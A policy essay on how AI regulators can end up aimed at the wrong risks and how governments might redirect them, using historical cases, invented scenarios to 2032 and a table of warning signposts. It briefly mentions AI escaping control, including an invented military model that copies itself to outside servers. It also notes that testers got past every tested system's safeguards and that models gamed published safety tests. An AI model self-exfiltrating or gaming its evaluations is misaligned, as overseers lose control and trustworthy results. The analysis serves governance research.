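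The evidence that oversight is weaker is clearer for models used inside companies. Kwon and Casper point out that internal models often lack the training that makes public ones refuse harmful requests, and may be able to change company code or start training runs. Under the EU's code of practice, developers must submit detailed reports on a model's abilities and risks only when they place it on the market. For internal models, regulators mainly get a general description of the company's safety procedures. California and New York get quarterly summaries without the underlying test results.

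Developers who move to another country will not necessarily find more lenient rules. China, for example, requires security assessments, although these do not cover models kept for research or internal use.

### Markets, chips and rivalry

Large markets can export their rules, because a company may find it easier to follow one strict standard everywhere than to run two versions of a product. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI developers still used the GDPR's terms in their privacy policies, but only the French company Mistral explicitly referred to the AI Act. But privacy policies are an unlikely place to find the Act's influence. According to CFG, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic have all signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

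The EU can also now restrict a model's access to its market (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Restricting market access has little effect on an army, which does not need European customers, or on a model that anyone can download. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, notes that requiring a foreign developer to appoint a European representative achieves little once copies of its model are circulating.

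A few governments have more direct control because chip supply is concentrated and the leading developers are on their territory. According to the University of Surrey, the American export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026 applied only to foreigners, but everyone lost access until 1 July because the company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice. GovAI suggests that American security policy may now limit Europeans' access to frontier AI more than regulation does.

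Governments may also start national AI projects for reasons unrelated to civilian rules. Barnett and Scher expect the US government to take more control as it recognises AI's military importance, much as fear of Nazi Germany helped to start the Manhattan Project. CFG proposes a "CERN for AI", a joint public laboratory, to promote European independence and safety research.

### What governments should conclude

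Barnett and Scher think the United States is likely to start a National Project, though they see high risks in it. It would have the advantage of putting safeguards under one authority, and a few projects would be easier to stop than many. They still prefer an international halt, because a national law leaves rival governments free to continue.

Abiri sees more danger in the fear of falling behind. If each country drops its safeguards to stay ahead, every country ends up less safe and none gains a lasting lead. On a popular ranking, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese model fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Abiri wants stronger regulation at home because deregulation would give a country a lead of only months.

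The same figures weaken Abiri's case for relying on domestic rules. If abilities spread that fast, countries without safeguards will soon have dangerous models even if no developer moves abroad. Abiri still makes a convincing case against abandoning rules for fear of displacement, but Barnett and Scher are more convincing when they argue that national rules are not enough.

### Telling displacement from growth elsewhere

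A fall in a country's share of world AI development does not show that developers have left. Suppose a country with strict rules has 40 units of training compute and the rest of the world has 60. Five years later, the country has 60 and the rest of the world has 140. The country's share has fallen from 40% to 30%, although its compute grew by half and every project may have stayed.

To show that regulation drove AI projects elsewhere, researchers would have to estimate what would have happened without the rules. They could compare projects that a new law covers with similar ones that it exempts. If only the covered projects moved, and did so soon after the law began to apply, regulation would be a likely cause. If both groups moved, a shared cause such as cheaper electricity would be a better explanation. Evidence that the same teams had moved, or that projects returned after a repeal, would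 strengthen the case that regulation was responsible.

Each destination needs its own data. For models kept inside companies, researchers would need to know whether the time between the end of training and release had grown only for models the rules cover. A long gap alone would not show that the rules caused it, because developers hold models back for other reasons. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected organisations this spring after it proved able to find and exploit software flaws at an alarming pace, according to AI Central. For military programmes, the best evidence would be developers giving up civilian customers to qualify for an exemption. Extending GovAI's dataset past August 2026 would show whether enforcement of the AI Act delays launches, but not where developers do their research, which regulators could ask them to report in confidence.

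## Whether misaimed capacity can be redirected

A government that learns its AI rules miss the main danger can try to redirect its existing regulator. The imaginary authority has 855 people working on something other than the most dangerous models. If an incident shows that the model below the computing threshold can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the government can reassign some of those people within weeks. A country with no AI authority would first have to pass a law and outbid AI companies for staff. On this optimistic view, even a badly aimed regulator is worth building, because a government can redirect a regulator faster than it can build one.

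### Path dependence

The pessimistic view is that a regulator's aim becomes harder to change over time. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, uses "path dependence" for processes in which each step in one direction makes the next step in that direction more likely. He illustrates it with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The chance of drawing red is 1/2 at first, 2/3 after one red, and 4/5 after three reds in a row. The ratio of colours eventually stabilises, but nobody can predict at the start what it will be.

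People who depend on a political arrangement learn specialised skills, build relationships and make commitments that would lose value if it changed. Around the imaginary authority, auditors would sell certificates, developers who had paid for theirs would not want rivals excused, and managers would owe their promotions to knowing the forms. Pierson thinks such processes are harder to reverse in politics than in markets. A regulator with an obsolete target has no competitor that could draw away its customers, as a company with an obsolete product would. Politicians also rarely look past the next election, and legislatures usually intend laws to be hard to change.

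The urn analogy overstates how fixed regulation is, because a parliament can scrap the existing system and start again. Path dependence makes this difficult and therefore rare, and it usually takes a disaster to get a majority for it.

### Layering, conversion and drift

Most change is less dramatic. Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010) describes three ways an institution can change while its original rules stay in place.

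**Layering** adds new rules on top of old ones, as EU legislators did when they added duties for general-purpose models to an AI Act designed around particular uses.

**Conversion** puts existing rules to a new use. The US Commerce Department did this in June 2026 when it restricted two Anthropic models with export controls, which it normally uses to keep sensitive goods from foreign rivals.

**Drift** happens when rules stay the same but their effect changes because the world has changed. For example, as algorithms improve, models need less computation to reach a given ability, so California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers fewer of the models with that ability. Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015), in *Drift and conversion*, point out that people who want change through drift only need to block updates to the rules. A developer whose models fall below a threshold can therefore benefit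 by lobbying against updates to it.

Which of these is likely depends on whether opponents can block change and how much discretion officials have in applying the rules. In the fourth, displacement, new rules replace the old ones altogether.

| | Officials have little discretion | Officials have much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Opponents can block change** | Layering | Drift |
| **Opponents cannot easily block change** | Displacement | Conversion |

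If an AI law fixes its targets in detail and certifiers and large developers have allies in parliament, the likely result is layering, in which the government would add a new unit for dangerous models while the other 855 people carried on as before. That would improve the regime, but the government would save little by having the old capacity because most of what it needed would be new.

Conversion makes the best use of existing capacity, but it can redirect that capacity toward any aim. Mahoney and Thelen describe how officials at the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which Congress had deliberately made weak, worked with civil rights groups and the courts to build one of the world's strongest affirmative action regimes. By contrast, Hacker and colleagues describe how corporations persuaded judges to use the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 against trade unions, although Congress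 had passed it to break up business trusts.

The categories also blur in practice. Rocco and Thurston (2013) warn in *From metaphors to measures* that scholars have lacked clear indicators for telling them apart.

### What transfers

The parts of a regulator's capacity differ in how well they survive a change of target.

General investigators transfer best to new risks, because preserving records, questioning a reluctant engineer and building a case that stands up in court take the same skills whether the case is about biased software or stolen model weights.

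Technical staff's skills are only partly transferable. A statistician who measures gaps in hiring rates can learn to run other tests, but it takes a virologist to judge whether a model's answer would really help someone make a virus. Some of that expertise exists elsewhere in government. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) rated whether governments could use particular capabilities in time during AI crises. They judged that existing institutions could partly absorb biological and cyber crises but were less able to handle a loss of control over AI. In the vast majority of cases, governments would need to prepare a capability beforehand to use it in time. This was a pilot covering 13 of 65 capabilities, with one or two ratings each, so its findings are only suggestive.

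Whether reporting duties can be extended to other risks depends on how the law defines an incident. If companies have to report only unlawful rejections of job applicants, the regulator will not hear about an AI system that helps someone with a pathogen. Guha and colleagues favour a wide duty to report harmful AI behaviour, from a wrong diagnosis to help with a pathogen. The office that receives the reports would pass each one to the responsible agency and record any that fall outside every agency's remit. The office needs few staff, and a large number of reports that no agency covers is early evidence that the regime is aimed at the wrong risks.

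A regulator can also use its power to stop a release against a new danger if it can withdraw products because they endanger the public, but not if it can withdraw them only for false certificates.

Statutory purpose, the aim that the law sets for the regulator, transfers worst because only the legislature can change it. It also limits how the regulator can use its other capacities, since a company can ask a court to stop an investigation that falls outside that purpose. But a parliament in a hurry can amend a law in days, and training a virologist takes much longer. The parts that are slow to build therefore mostly transfer, at least partly, and politicians can quickly change the part that doesn't once they want to.

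### Hadfield's case for legal infrastructure

If some parts of a regime transfer better than others, a government that is unsure which risks to target could build those parts first. Hadfield (2026) makes roughly this argument in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*. She thinks debate about AI law focuses too much on what the rules should be and too little on the systems that produce and apply them.

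Hadfield's first proposal, published with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in 2023, is a national register of the most advanced models. Developers would confidentially tell the government a model's size and training data, how they tested it and what they know about its dangers. They would not have to meet any safety standard. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so suspending a registration would work as an "off-switch". If one developer disclosed a dangerous ability that others had not tested for, officials could quickly halt other models too. Hadfield hopes the register's expert staff would become the "seed crystal" for whatever agencies later prove necessary.

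The register is a good answer to disagreement about priorities, because someone worried about discrimination and someone worried about pandemics could both use it. It is less helpful against models that nobody has registered. Hadfield suggested a threshold just above the largest model of 2023, and she expected it to change. The small model that the imaginary authority cannot inspect would not be on the register unless officials had lowered the threshold in time. The off-switch also depends on buyers checking a model's status, perhaps every time they use it, which a criminal with a downloaded copy would not do.

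Hadfield has also proposed a regulatory market, with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The government would set an outcome, such as a model not increasing the risk of a biological attack, and license competing private firms to work out the tests. AI developers would have to hire one of these firms. To change the target, the government would announce a new outcome, and the firms would have a commercial reason to develop tests for it. But they would also have a reason to please the developers who pay them. Hadfield replies that a firm that failed to deliver the outcome would lose its licence, and so all its customers. That works only if officials can tell that the firm has failed, which is hard for a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

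### FEMA before and after Hurricane Katrina

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has changed direction more than once. In the 1980s it spent heavily on preparing the government to survive a nuclear war, and it performed badly after Hurricane Andrew in 1992. From 1993 a new director, James Lee Witt, moved people and equipment to natural disasters, and the agency's response to that summer's Midwest floods won wide praise. Redirection can therefore work within months, at least when an agency has a committed director and a recent embarrassing failure.

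After the attacks of September 2001, Congress put FEMA into the new Department of Homeland Security. *Homeland Security* (2005), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that the department gave state and local governments $11.3 billion over four years, mainly to prepare for terrorism. Twelve of the 15 emergencies the department used for planning were terrorist attacks.

The best evidence for the optimistic view is in GAO's report, published seven weeks before Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005. Of the 36 capabilities that the department wanted from police, firefighters and other emergency workers, 30 were useful for both terrorist attacks and natural disasters. Search and rescue, for example, is much the same after a bombing as after a storm. The exceptions were mostly for preventing attacks, such as intelligence work, which can't prevent a hurricane.

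Katrina killed more than 1,000 people, and the response was a notorious failure. The House investigation's report, *A Failure of Initiative*, shows how preparing for terrorism could fail to help with natural disasters, even where the two needs overlapped. New Orleans had asked to spend federal money on cheap flat-bottomed boats for flood rescues. The Department of Homeland Security refused because its rules tied the money to attacks with weapons of mass destruction. FEMA's capacity had also shrunk. It had lost many of its experienced disaster staff, and its director said its core budget had fallen by 14.8% since it joined the department.

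Officials had plenty of warning. President Bush issued two directives in 2003 telling the department to prepare for all hazards, but according to Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005), it agreed to shift its focus only in 2005, and it gave itself until October 2008 to put the new approach fully into practice. In April 2005 the president of the state emergency managers' association told Congress that the country would fail to cope with another hurricane season like 2004's in five years' time. History News Network reports that he and colleagues repeated the warning to the head of the department two weeks before Katrina.

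The department's inspector general blamed its focus on terrorism, according to WUNC's *Report Slams Homeland Response to Katrina* (2006). That is probably only part of the explanation. The House report notes that some of FEMA's response was larger than any before it and might have been enough for a smaller storm. The Heritage Foundation argues that FEMA never had the resources for a disaster on that scale.

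Congress gave FEMA back much of its preparedness work in 2006, but grant spending changed less. In 2019 about 75% of FEMA's preparedness grants still went to programmes linked to counterterrorism, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *FEMA spending priorities not on natural disasters*. Fortune (2020) found that even after two hurricanes did more than $50 billion of damage in 2018, much of Florida's request was for police communications, SWAT training and bomb detection. A Florida spokeswoman replied that hurricane crews had relied on equipment bought with these grants. Counterterrorism grants can also fund equipment that is useful in hurricanes, so the 75% figure alone does not show how much of the money was wasted.

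### The British and American institutes

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test frontier models. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute, gave it a new team on criminal misuse and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. They needed only an announcement to make the change, because the institute had no statute to amend. Much of its work on severe risks continued. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on AI alignment. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, said the institute had found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested.

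The US institute, part of the Commerce Department, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented this as a break with regulation, but CAISI kept the job of testing models for help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons. It also gained the more geopolitical task of assessing foreign models. In September 2025 it reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek's models were less capable than American ones and much easier for attackers to hijack.

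Both institutes kept most of their capabilities through a change of name and political direction. This supports the optimists, with two reservations. First, the institutes moved between fairly similar risks, which call for similar testers. Second, they could change focus easily because neither had the power to stop a release, so companies had little reason to fight over what they tested for. A later minister could just as easily direct the testers to something trivial, and people who put discrimination first can reasonably say that this has already happened in Britain.

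### China's registers and frontier risks

China quickly reused an existing filing system to regulate new kinds of AI. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose videos for users, took effect in March 2022 and required companies to file details with the internet regulator. Rules on synthetic media used the same system from January 2023. Rules on generative AI extended it to chatbots in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. By then, officials already had the forms they needed, and they and the companies knew whom to contact.

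In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee published version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers frontier risks such as help with biological and nuclear weapons and AI escaping human control. But the framework is guidance, and the tests that developers run before filing a chatbot are still largely about content and do not cover AI escaping human control. Officials could easily add questions about pathogens, because developers already run these tests on every public chatbot. A loss-of-control test would be harder to add, because nobody yet has a reliable one.

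### What the EU's AI Office can do now

The AI Office hardly needs redirecting, because the code of practice for general-purpose models already requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, order a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, and restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. An independent scientific panel can alert the Commission to dangers.

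But it cannot make developers wait for approval before release, and its evaluation unit is small. National inspectors won't quickly make up the shortage, because they specialise in other things. The EU added rules aimed at the right risks to its law but moved little capacity into enforcing them.

### Redirection time and warning time

Redirection helps only if it finishes before the harm occurs. China took less than nine months to extend its rules to generative AI. The EU's duties on general-purpose models applied about 32 months after ChatGPT's release, though the EU was still writing its law for much of that time, and it could not enforce them for another year. The Department of Homeland Security gave itself nearly five years to redirect its work, but the harm came after 20 months.

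Nobody knows how much warning regulators would get of a dangerous AI ability. A careful developer may be the first to find such an ability and restrict it, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so the time rivals take to catch up is a rough guide. The best Chinese model closed most of its gap with the best American one in the 13 months to February 2025. A regulator might therefore have about a year before less careful developers had the same ability.

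Suppose a warning comes between zero and four years before the harm, with every lead time equally likely. All the numbers here are invented.

| Starting point | Time needed after the warning | Chance of being ready |
|---|---|---|
| No regulator | 3 years | 25% |
| Misaimed regulator, easy to turn | 1.5 years | 62.5% |
| Misaimed regulator that resists and delays any replacement | 3.5 years | 12.5% |

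If being ready would prevent 40 units of harm, a regulator that is easy to redirect is worth 0.375 × 40 = 15 units more than having none. Building it first makes sense if its paperwork and delays do less than 15 units of net harm in the meantime. A regulator that resists redirection is 5 units worse than having none, even if running it has no other downside.

A country with a stubborn regulator (the last row) can be worse off than a country with no regulator, even if its government starts a new one beside the old. The old regulator may employ the few experts available, its allies may fight for the budget, and voters may believe that the problem already has an agency. Guha and colleagues expect turf wars if a new AI agency has to share its subject with existing ones, and cite Homeland Security as a warning.

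Starting with a misaimed regulator is therefore better than having none when it has general investigators, wide rights to information and the power to stop releases on broad safety grounds, and when officials can change its priorities without a new law. It is worse than none when the law fixes a narrow target and a profitable industry grows up around that target. A short enough warning can make these differences irrelevant. If the longest plausible warning in the example were one year, none of the three countries would be ready, and only a regulator already aimed at the right danger could help.

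## Writing these futures into a scenario set and watching for them

A government may get only a year's warning of a dangerous AI ability, so it has to notice beforehand if its regulator is focused on the wrong risks. It is more likely to notice if its planners have already worked through a future in which the regulator makes that mistake.

### Replacing one governance axis with two

Suppose a planner has four axes with two outcomes each: capability (slow or fast progress), access (few or many leading developers), cooperation (rivalry, or shared standards that countries enforce) and governance (weak or strong). These axes give 16 combinations. Splitting governance into two axes, capacity and aim, would give 32, but the planner can avoid most of the extra 16.

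The planner first states which risks count as priorities. In the futures below, they are AI-enabled attacks and losses of control over AI that would kill more than 1,000 people before 2040.

The Government Office for Science scores its axes from 1 to 5, and the same scale works for capacity and aim.

| Score | Capacity | Aim: share of effort that falls on priority risks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No dedicated staff or powers | Under 10% |
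| 2 | A few officials who can ask but not compel | 10–30% |
| 3 | Officials can compel answers but seldom punish | 30–50% |
| 4 | Skilled inspectors who regularly impose penalties | 50–75% |
| 5 | Inspectors can also test any system the law covers and stop it quickly | Over 75% |

A regime is misdirected if it scores 4 or 5 for capacity and 3 or less for aim. The planner should not average the two scores, because a regime that scores 5 for capacity and 1 for aim would then look the same as one that scores 3 for both.

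Prabhakar and colleagues score real policies against similar worded levels, and some of their rules are worth copying. They fix a cutoff date so that later laws don't change earlier scores. They also mark an item "not scorable", instead of giving it the lowest score, when the documents don't show whether a provision exists. The second rule matters especially for scoring aim, because outsiders often can't find out how a regulator's staff spend their time.

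When governance capacity is low, it matters little which risks regulation targets, so the planner can keep weak governance as a single outcome. Governance then has three outcomes: weak, strong and well aimed, and strong but misdirected. The other three axes have two outcomes each, so there are 8 × 3 = 24 combinations in total.

The planner then looks for pairs of outcomes that cannot occur together. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey 2022) gives three grounds for excluding a pair: it is a logical contradiction, it is very unlikely in practice, or it breaks a normative constraint, which analysts should label clearly. Shared standards that countries enforce contradict weak governance, because weak governance could not enforce them. Excluding this pair removes 4 combinations. If the planner also thinks that only a few companies could afford fast progress, another 5 are removed, which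 leaves 15. The same exclusions would have reduced the original 16 to 9.

Ritchey also advises analysts to stay open to combinations that look strange at first. Strong governance that leaves people in danger may look like a contradiction to someone used to rating governance on a single scale, and a group checking pairs in a hurry could easily reject it.

The final set can still have five stories. A misdirected future deserves a place if some decision would be right in it but wrong in its well-aimed counterpart, or the reverse. Doubling the regulator's budget is one such decision, because it makes people safer only if the regulator works on the right risks. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) notes that the policy value of scenarios depends on transparent construction and a clear link to decisions. Planners should therefore list the decisions before they choose the futures, or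 they may keep the stories they like best.

The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) advises planners to concentrate on futures that are plausible, consequential and poorly prepared for. Planners are poorly prepared for misdirected governance, since existing scenario sets mostly omit it.

### Three futures to 2032

These futures are invented, and each takes place in a different country. Each country would get a capacity score on a single scale from weak to strong.

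**Licensed Incumbents.** In 2027 criminals use a leading model to shut down a hospital network, and parliament requires a licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The new authority has plenty of money but few experts, so the four largest developers lend it forty. By 2028 the licence criteria follow those developers' procedures, and an application runs to 600 pages. Companies that already hold a licence wait four months for a decision, while newcomers wait fifteen. Two newcomers run out of money and sell themselves to licence holders. By 2030 more than 200 models worldwide are above the threshold, as Epoch AI projects from current trends, and the authority hires 300 more people to read files.

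Meanwhile, small models are catching up. According to *Beyond Training*, an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10²⁴ in one that makes many attempts or reasons for longer. In 2031 the authority asks parliament for the power to test any model. Licence holders object because they sell dozens of small models, startups object to the cost, and parliament postpones the vote. In 2032 a small group uses an unlicensed model to make a toxin. Officials and companies spend about a fifth of their effort testing for dangerous abilities, but they test only licensed models. The country scores 5 for capacity and 2 for aim, but it would score 5 on a single scale.

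**Civilian Freeze.** In 2027 a hospital's triage software sends home patients with sepsis, and 60 of them die. Parliament forbids companies to supply any new AI system to hospitals, schools or the public until they have proved it safe, but exempts defence. A review office with 1,200 staff enforces the rule strictly. By 2029 it has approved 3 of 140 applications, and doctors in neighbouring countries use cancer-screening tools that the country's citizens cannot get.

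The country's two leading developers cannot sell their next models at home, so they accept contracts from the defence ministry and assign their best researchers to them. A third developer moves to a country with spare chips and few rules. A rival government learns of the defence projects and expands its own. In 2032 a military model copies itself to outside servers during an exercise. The ministry tells the review office eleven days later. The office can seize any civilian computer in the country, but none of its staff have tested a model that capable. About 5% of the country's regulatory effort goes to the priority risks. The country scores 4 for capacity, because the office cannot enter defence sites, and 1 for aim, though a single scale would give it a 4.

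Governments are already building some of the computers that this future would need. Stanford HAI counts 44 state-backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia in 2025, up from 3 in 2018. In November 2025 the United States launched the Genesis Mission, a national project led by the Department of Energy to speed up science with AI. Neither is evidence that developers are escaping civilian rules.

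**Approved Answers.** Faked videos disrupt an election in 2027, and the new government requires every public chatbot to pass a safety test. An independent board publishes 1,500 questions about weapons, fraud, child abuse and false claims about voting. Developers train their models on the published questions, so in 2028 the board makes the test secret. This is a sensible response to cheating, but outsiders can no longer see the questions. During a corruption scandal in 2029, the government replaces the board with a department of the interior ministry, which adds 400 questions about ministers and fails models that accurately repeat what newspapers have reported.

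The department promotes people who find political failures, and the board's biologists leave. Nobody updates the weapons questions, and models pass by refusing the old wordings. By the election of 2031 most voters get their news from approved chatbots, and the government wins comfortably. Documents leaked in 2032 show that the department spends 8% of its staff time on weapons and loss of control. The country scores 5 for capacity and 1 for aim, but it would score 5 on a single scale. Someone who puts free elections first would judge this regime even more harshly, because it damages elections as well as neglecting the priority risks.

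### How one failure leads to another

The Government Office for Science points out that the real future could move from one scenario into another, and it could easily move between these three. The toxin attack in Licensed Incumbents might frighten parliament into a Civilian Freeze. Licensed Incumbents could also turn into Approved Answers, because a minister who wanted to influence what chatbots say would have only four large companies to pressure, and each would need its licence renewed. A Civilian Freeze could leave the government as the only user of the most capable models, which is one of the routes to an AI-enabled coup.

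Such a chain is usually easier to break early. In Licensed Incumbents, the authority could pay enough to hire its own experts in 2027, before borrowed staff write the criteria. In Approved Answers, the board could publish each set of questions after using it. Developers would not see the test in advance, and the public would soon find out if someone had added questions about ministers. By 2031 both reforms would be much harder, because the people who gain from the existing system could block them.

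### Signposts

Planners also need a way to tell whether one of these futures is arriving. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that RAND developed for the US Army, in which planners list the assumptions behind a plan and work out which could fail. It defines a signpost as "an event or threshold that clearly indicates the changing vulnerability of an assumption". A government that relies on its AI regulator assumes that most of the regulator's effort goes to the priority risks.

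Dewar and colleagues also recommend two kinds of action. A shaping action is meant to keep the assumption true, or to make it fail if that would be better. One example is a law requiring parliament to vote on the computing threshold every year. A hedging action prepares for the assumption to fail, for example by training more model testers than the present rules require.

The levels in the table are judgements that nobody has yet tested against real regimes. They show when a planner should start asking questions.

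| Failure | Signpost | Source of data | Level that should cause concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdirection of any kind | Share of enforcement by type of harm | Case registers, staff hours | Under half on priority risks for two years |
| | Incident reports that fall outside every agency's remit | Incident reporting office | More than one in five |
| Capture | New entrants licensed | Licence register | None in two years, or newcomers wait twice as long as licence holders |
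| | Who testifies on rules and drafts them | Hearing records, committee lists | Industry supplies over half, or a group the rule is meant to protect has nobody |
| Compliance theatre | Audits that change a product | Audit reports, product version records | Fewer than one in 20 |
| | Measured harm before and after the rule | Researchers' own tests | No change after two years of high compliance |
| Outdated threshold | Time since anyone last revised the number | Statute book | Two years |
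| | Dangerous abilities in models below the threshold | Independent tests | Any model that matches one the rule covered a year earlier |
| Precautionary freeze | Approvals pending | Regulator's records | Typical wait over a year and still rising |
| | Uses approved by careful foreign regulators but not at home | Foreign registers | A gap of more than two years |
| Entrenchment | Refusals on political questions | Repeated tests by outsiders in several languages | Over 10%, or a sudden rise after a rule changes |
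| | Rejections without reasons or a right of appeal | Court records, developers' reports | Any |
| Displacement | Share of frontier training under exemptions | Procurement records, confidential reports to the regulator | Over a quarter, or double the previous year's |
| | Time from the end of training to release | Developers' reports | Doubles for models the rules cover but not for others |

The signpost about who testifies and drafts resembles a measure in *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), which compares the groups named in a policy document with its witnesses and drafters and calls missing affected groups a "standing gap". According to Stanford HAI, industry supplied 37% of the witnesses on AI in the US Congress in 2025, more than any other group, while academics supplied 15%. Industry's share is below the level in the table, and a witness list doesn't show whom legislators listened to.

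A computing threshold can become outdated within two years. At the growth rate in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the largest training runs become 16 times bigger in that time, and the EU has no automatic formula for adjusting its threshold.

Counting the models above a compute threshold can show that the threshold catches too many models, but not that it misses dangerous ones. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models it estimated were above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and 22 more that were probably below it but that it could not rule out. Epoch AI has to estimate many models' training compute from their test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A planner should therefore ignore small changes in the number of models near the threshold.

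The 10% level for political refusals lies between the results for American and Chinese models in Pan and Xu's study.

### How much a sign should change a planner's mind

Suppose a planner thinks that a quarter of high-capacity regimes are drifting off target, and that one sign, such as audits that almost never change a product, appears in 60% of drifting regimes and 20% of the others. Out of 100 regimes, the sign appears in 15 of the 25 that are drifting and 15 of the 75 that are not. Half of the regimes with the sign are drifting, so seeing it in a regime should raise the planner's estimate that the regime is drifting from 25% to 50%. If the sign is absent, the estimate should fall to 10 in 70, or about 14%.

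Now suppose the planner sees another sign that is twice as likely in a drifting regime as in a well-aimed one. This doubles the odds of drift from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 67%. The calculation assumes that the signs are independent within each type of regime, so that having one sign does not make the other more likely.

Real signs are rarely independent. If a regulator loses a third of its staff, applications pile up, few newcomers get licences and nobody reviews the threshold. Three signposts in the table then reach their level of concern because of the staff loss, which has nothing to do with the regulator's aim. Suppose that, among regimes with the first sign, the second appears in 80% of the drifting ones and 60% of the rest. Seeing both raises the estimate only to 57%. If the signs always appear together, the second adds nothing.

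Sarma and colleagues advise planners to combine several imperfect signals instead of relying on one metric. This works best when the signals come from different sources. Court records and a university's tests of hiring software are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason, but two figures from the regulator's annual report may well be.

Sarma and colleagues also want explicit triggers for reassessment, and a small example supports using signposts as those triggers. Suppose an overhaul of the regulator costs 6 units and saves 10 if the regime is drifting, but nothing if it is not. An inquiry that would settle whether it is drifting costs 1. If the estimated chance of drift is 50%, ordering the overhaul immediately loses 1 unit on average (0.5 × 10 − 6). Holding the inquiry first, and overhauling only if it finds drift, gains 1 (0.5 × 4 − 1). The inquiry is still the better choice at 67%, and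 an immediate overhaul becomes better only above about 83%. With these costs, even two independent signs justify an inquiry but not an immediate overhaul.

### False alarms in young regimes

A new regulator can look misdirected just because it is new. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Minor violations are quicker to prove, so a new regulator's first penalties will tend to be for those, even if most of its staff are working on serious ones.

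Suppose that during their first two years, 60% of drifting regimes and 50% of well-aimed ones impose mostly minor penalties. A planner who sees this record should raise the estimated probability of drift only from 25% to 29%. The planner should therefore wait about two years before drawing conclusions from a regulator's cases. Some features are informative from the first day, such as whether developers can appeal, who can change the threshold, and whether anyone inspects exempt projects.

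Low capacity can also cause slow starts. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight EU member states had told the Commission about their single contact points for AI supervision. This is evidence of low capacity in the other countries, but it doesn't show what their authorities will look for once they are running.

Incident reports can cause false alarms however old they are. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) warns that rising counts are likely to make people think AI is becoming more hazardous when it is only becoming more common. If use triples and incidents double, incidents per use have fallen by a third. Planners therefore need figures on AI use as well as on incidents.

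### Gaming the indicators

Once a government publishes these indicators, people will try to improve the figures without improving the regime. A licensing authority can approve one tiny newcomer each year. An auditor can ask for a new line in the user manual and record it as a change to the product. Officials can shorten the queue by returning applications as incomplete, which resets the waiting time. A developer can make its model answer the political questions on a well-known list but still refuse similar ones.

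Dewar and colleagues thought the main difficulty with signposts was making sure that they are unambiguous and that nobody has produced them to mislead. AI testing has a similar problem. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often lose their value within two years of release, as models reach the top scores. They recommend regularly writing new questions and keeping some private.

Outsiders should also measure some of the governance signposts. A university could choose 50 audits at random each year and judge whether the resulting changes made the product safer. Researchers could write new political questions for each round of tests and publish them afterwards. Keeping the questions permanently secret would make the tests even harder to game, but also easier to abuse, as in Approved Answers. The people who choose the questions should therefore not work for the ministers the questions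 are about.

### One policy that works in all three futures and one that does not

Mengesha and colleagues look for "no-regret" capabilities, which help in many scenarios without doing serious harm in any. An independent testing team would be a good candidate. It would have a legal right to test any model it chose, however much computation went into training it and whether a company or an army owned it. The team would report to parliament, publish whatever it safely could and have no power to block a release.

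In Licensed Incumbents, the team could test the small model that the authority has no power over. In Civilian Freeze, members with security clearance could examine the military model before the exercise, which would give the country people experienced in testing such models. The defence ministry would resist this, so the law would have to define the team's access precisely. In Approved Answers, the team could tell the public that approved models were withholding accurate news about ministers while still helping people make weapons.

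The policy is weakest in Approved Answers, because a government that replaced the testing board could also replace this team. Fixed terms and appointment by several parties would make that harder, if parliament passed these rules before the scandal. Even a captured team would be less useful to a censor than the ministry's department, because the team couldn't keep a model off the market.

A right to test any model also suits different rates of technical progress. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that governance should remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. A fixed computing threshold doesn't meet that condition, but a team that can choose which models to test may, if it has enough staff to keep up.

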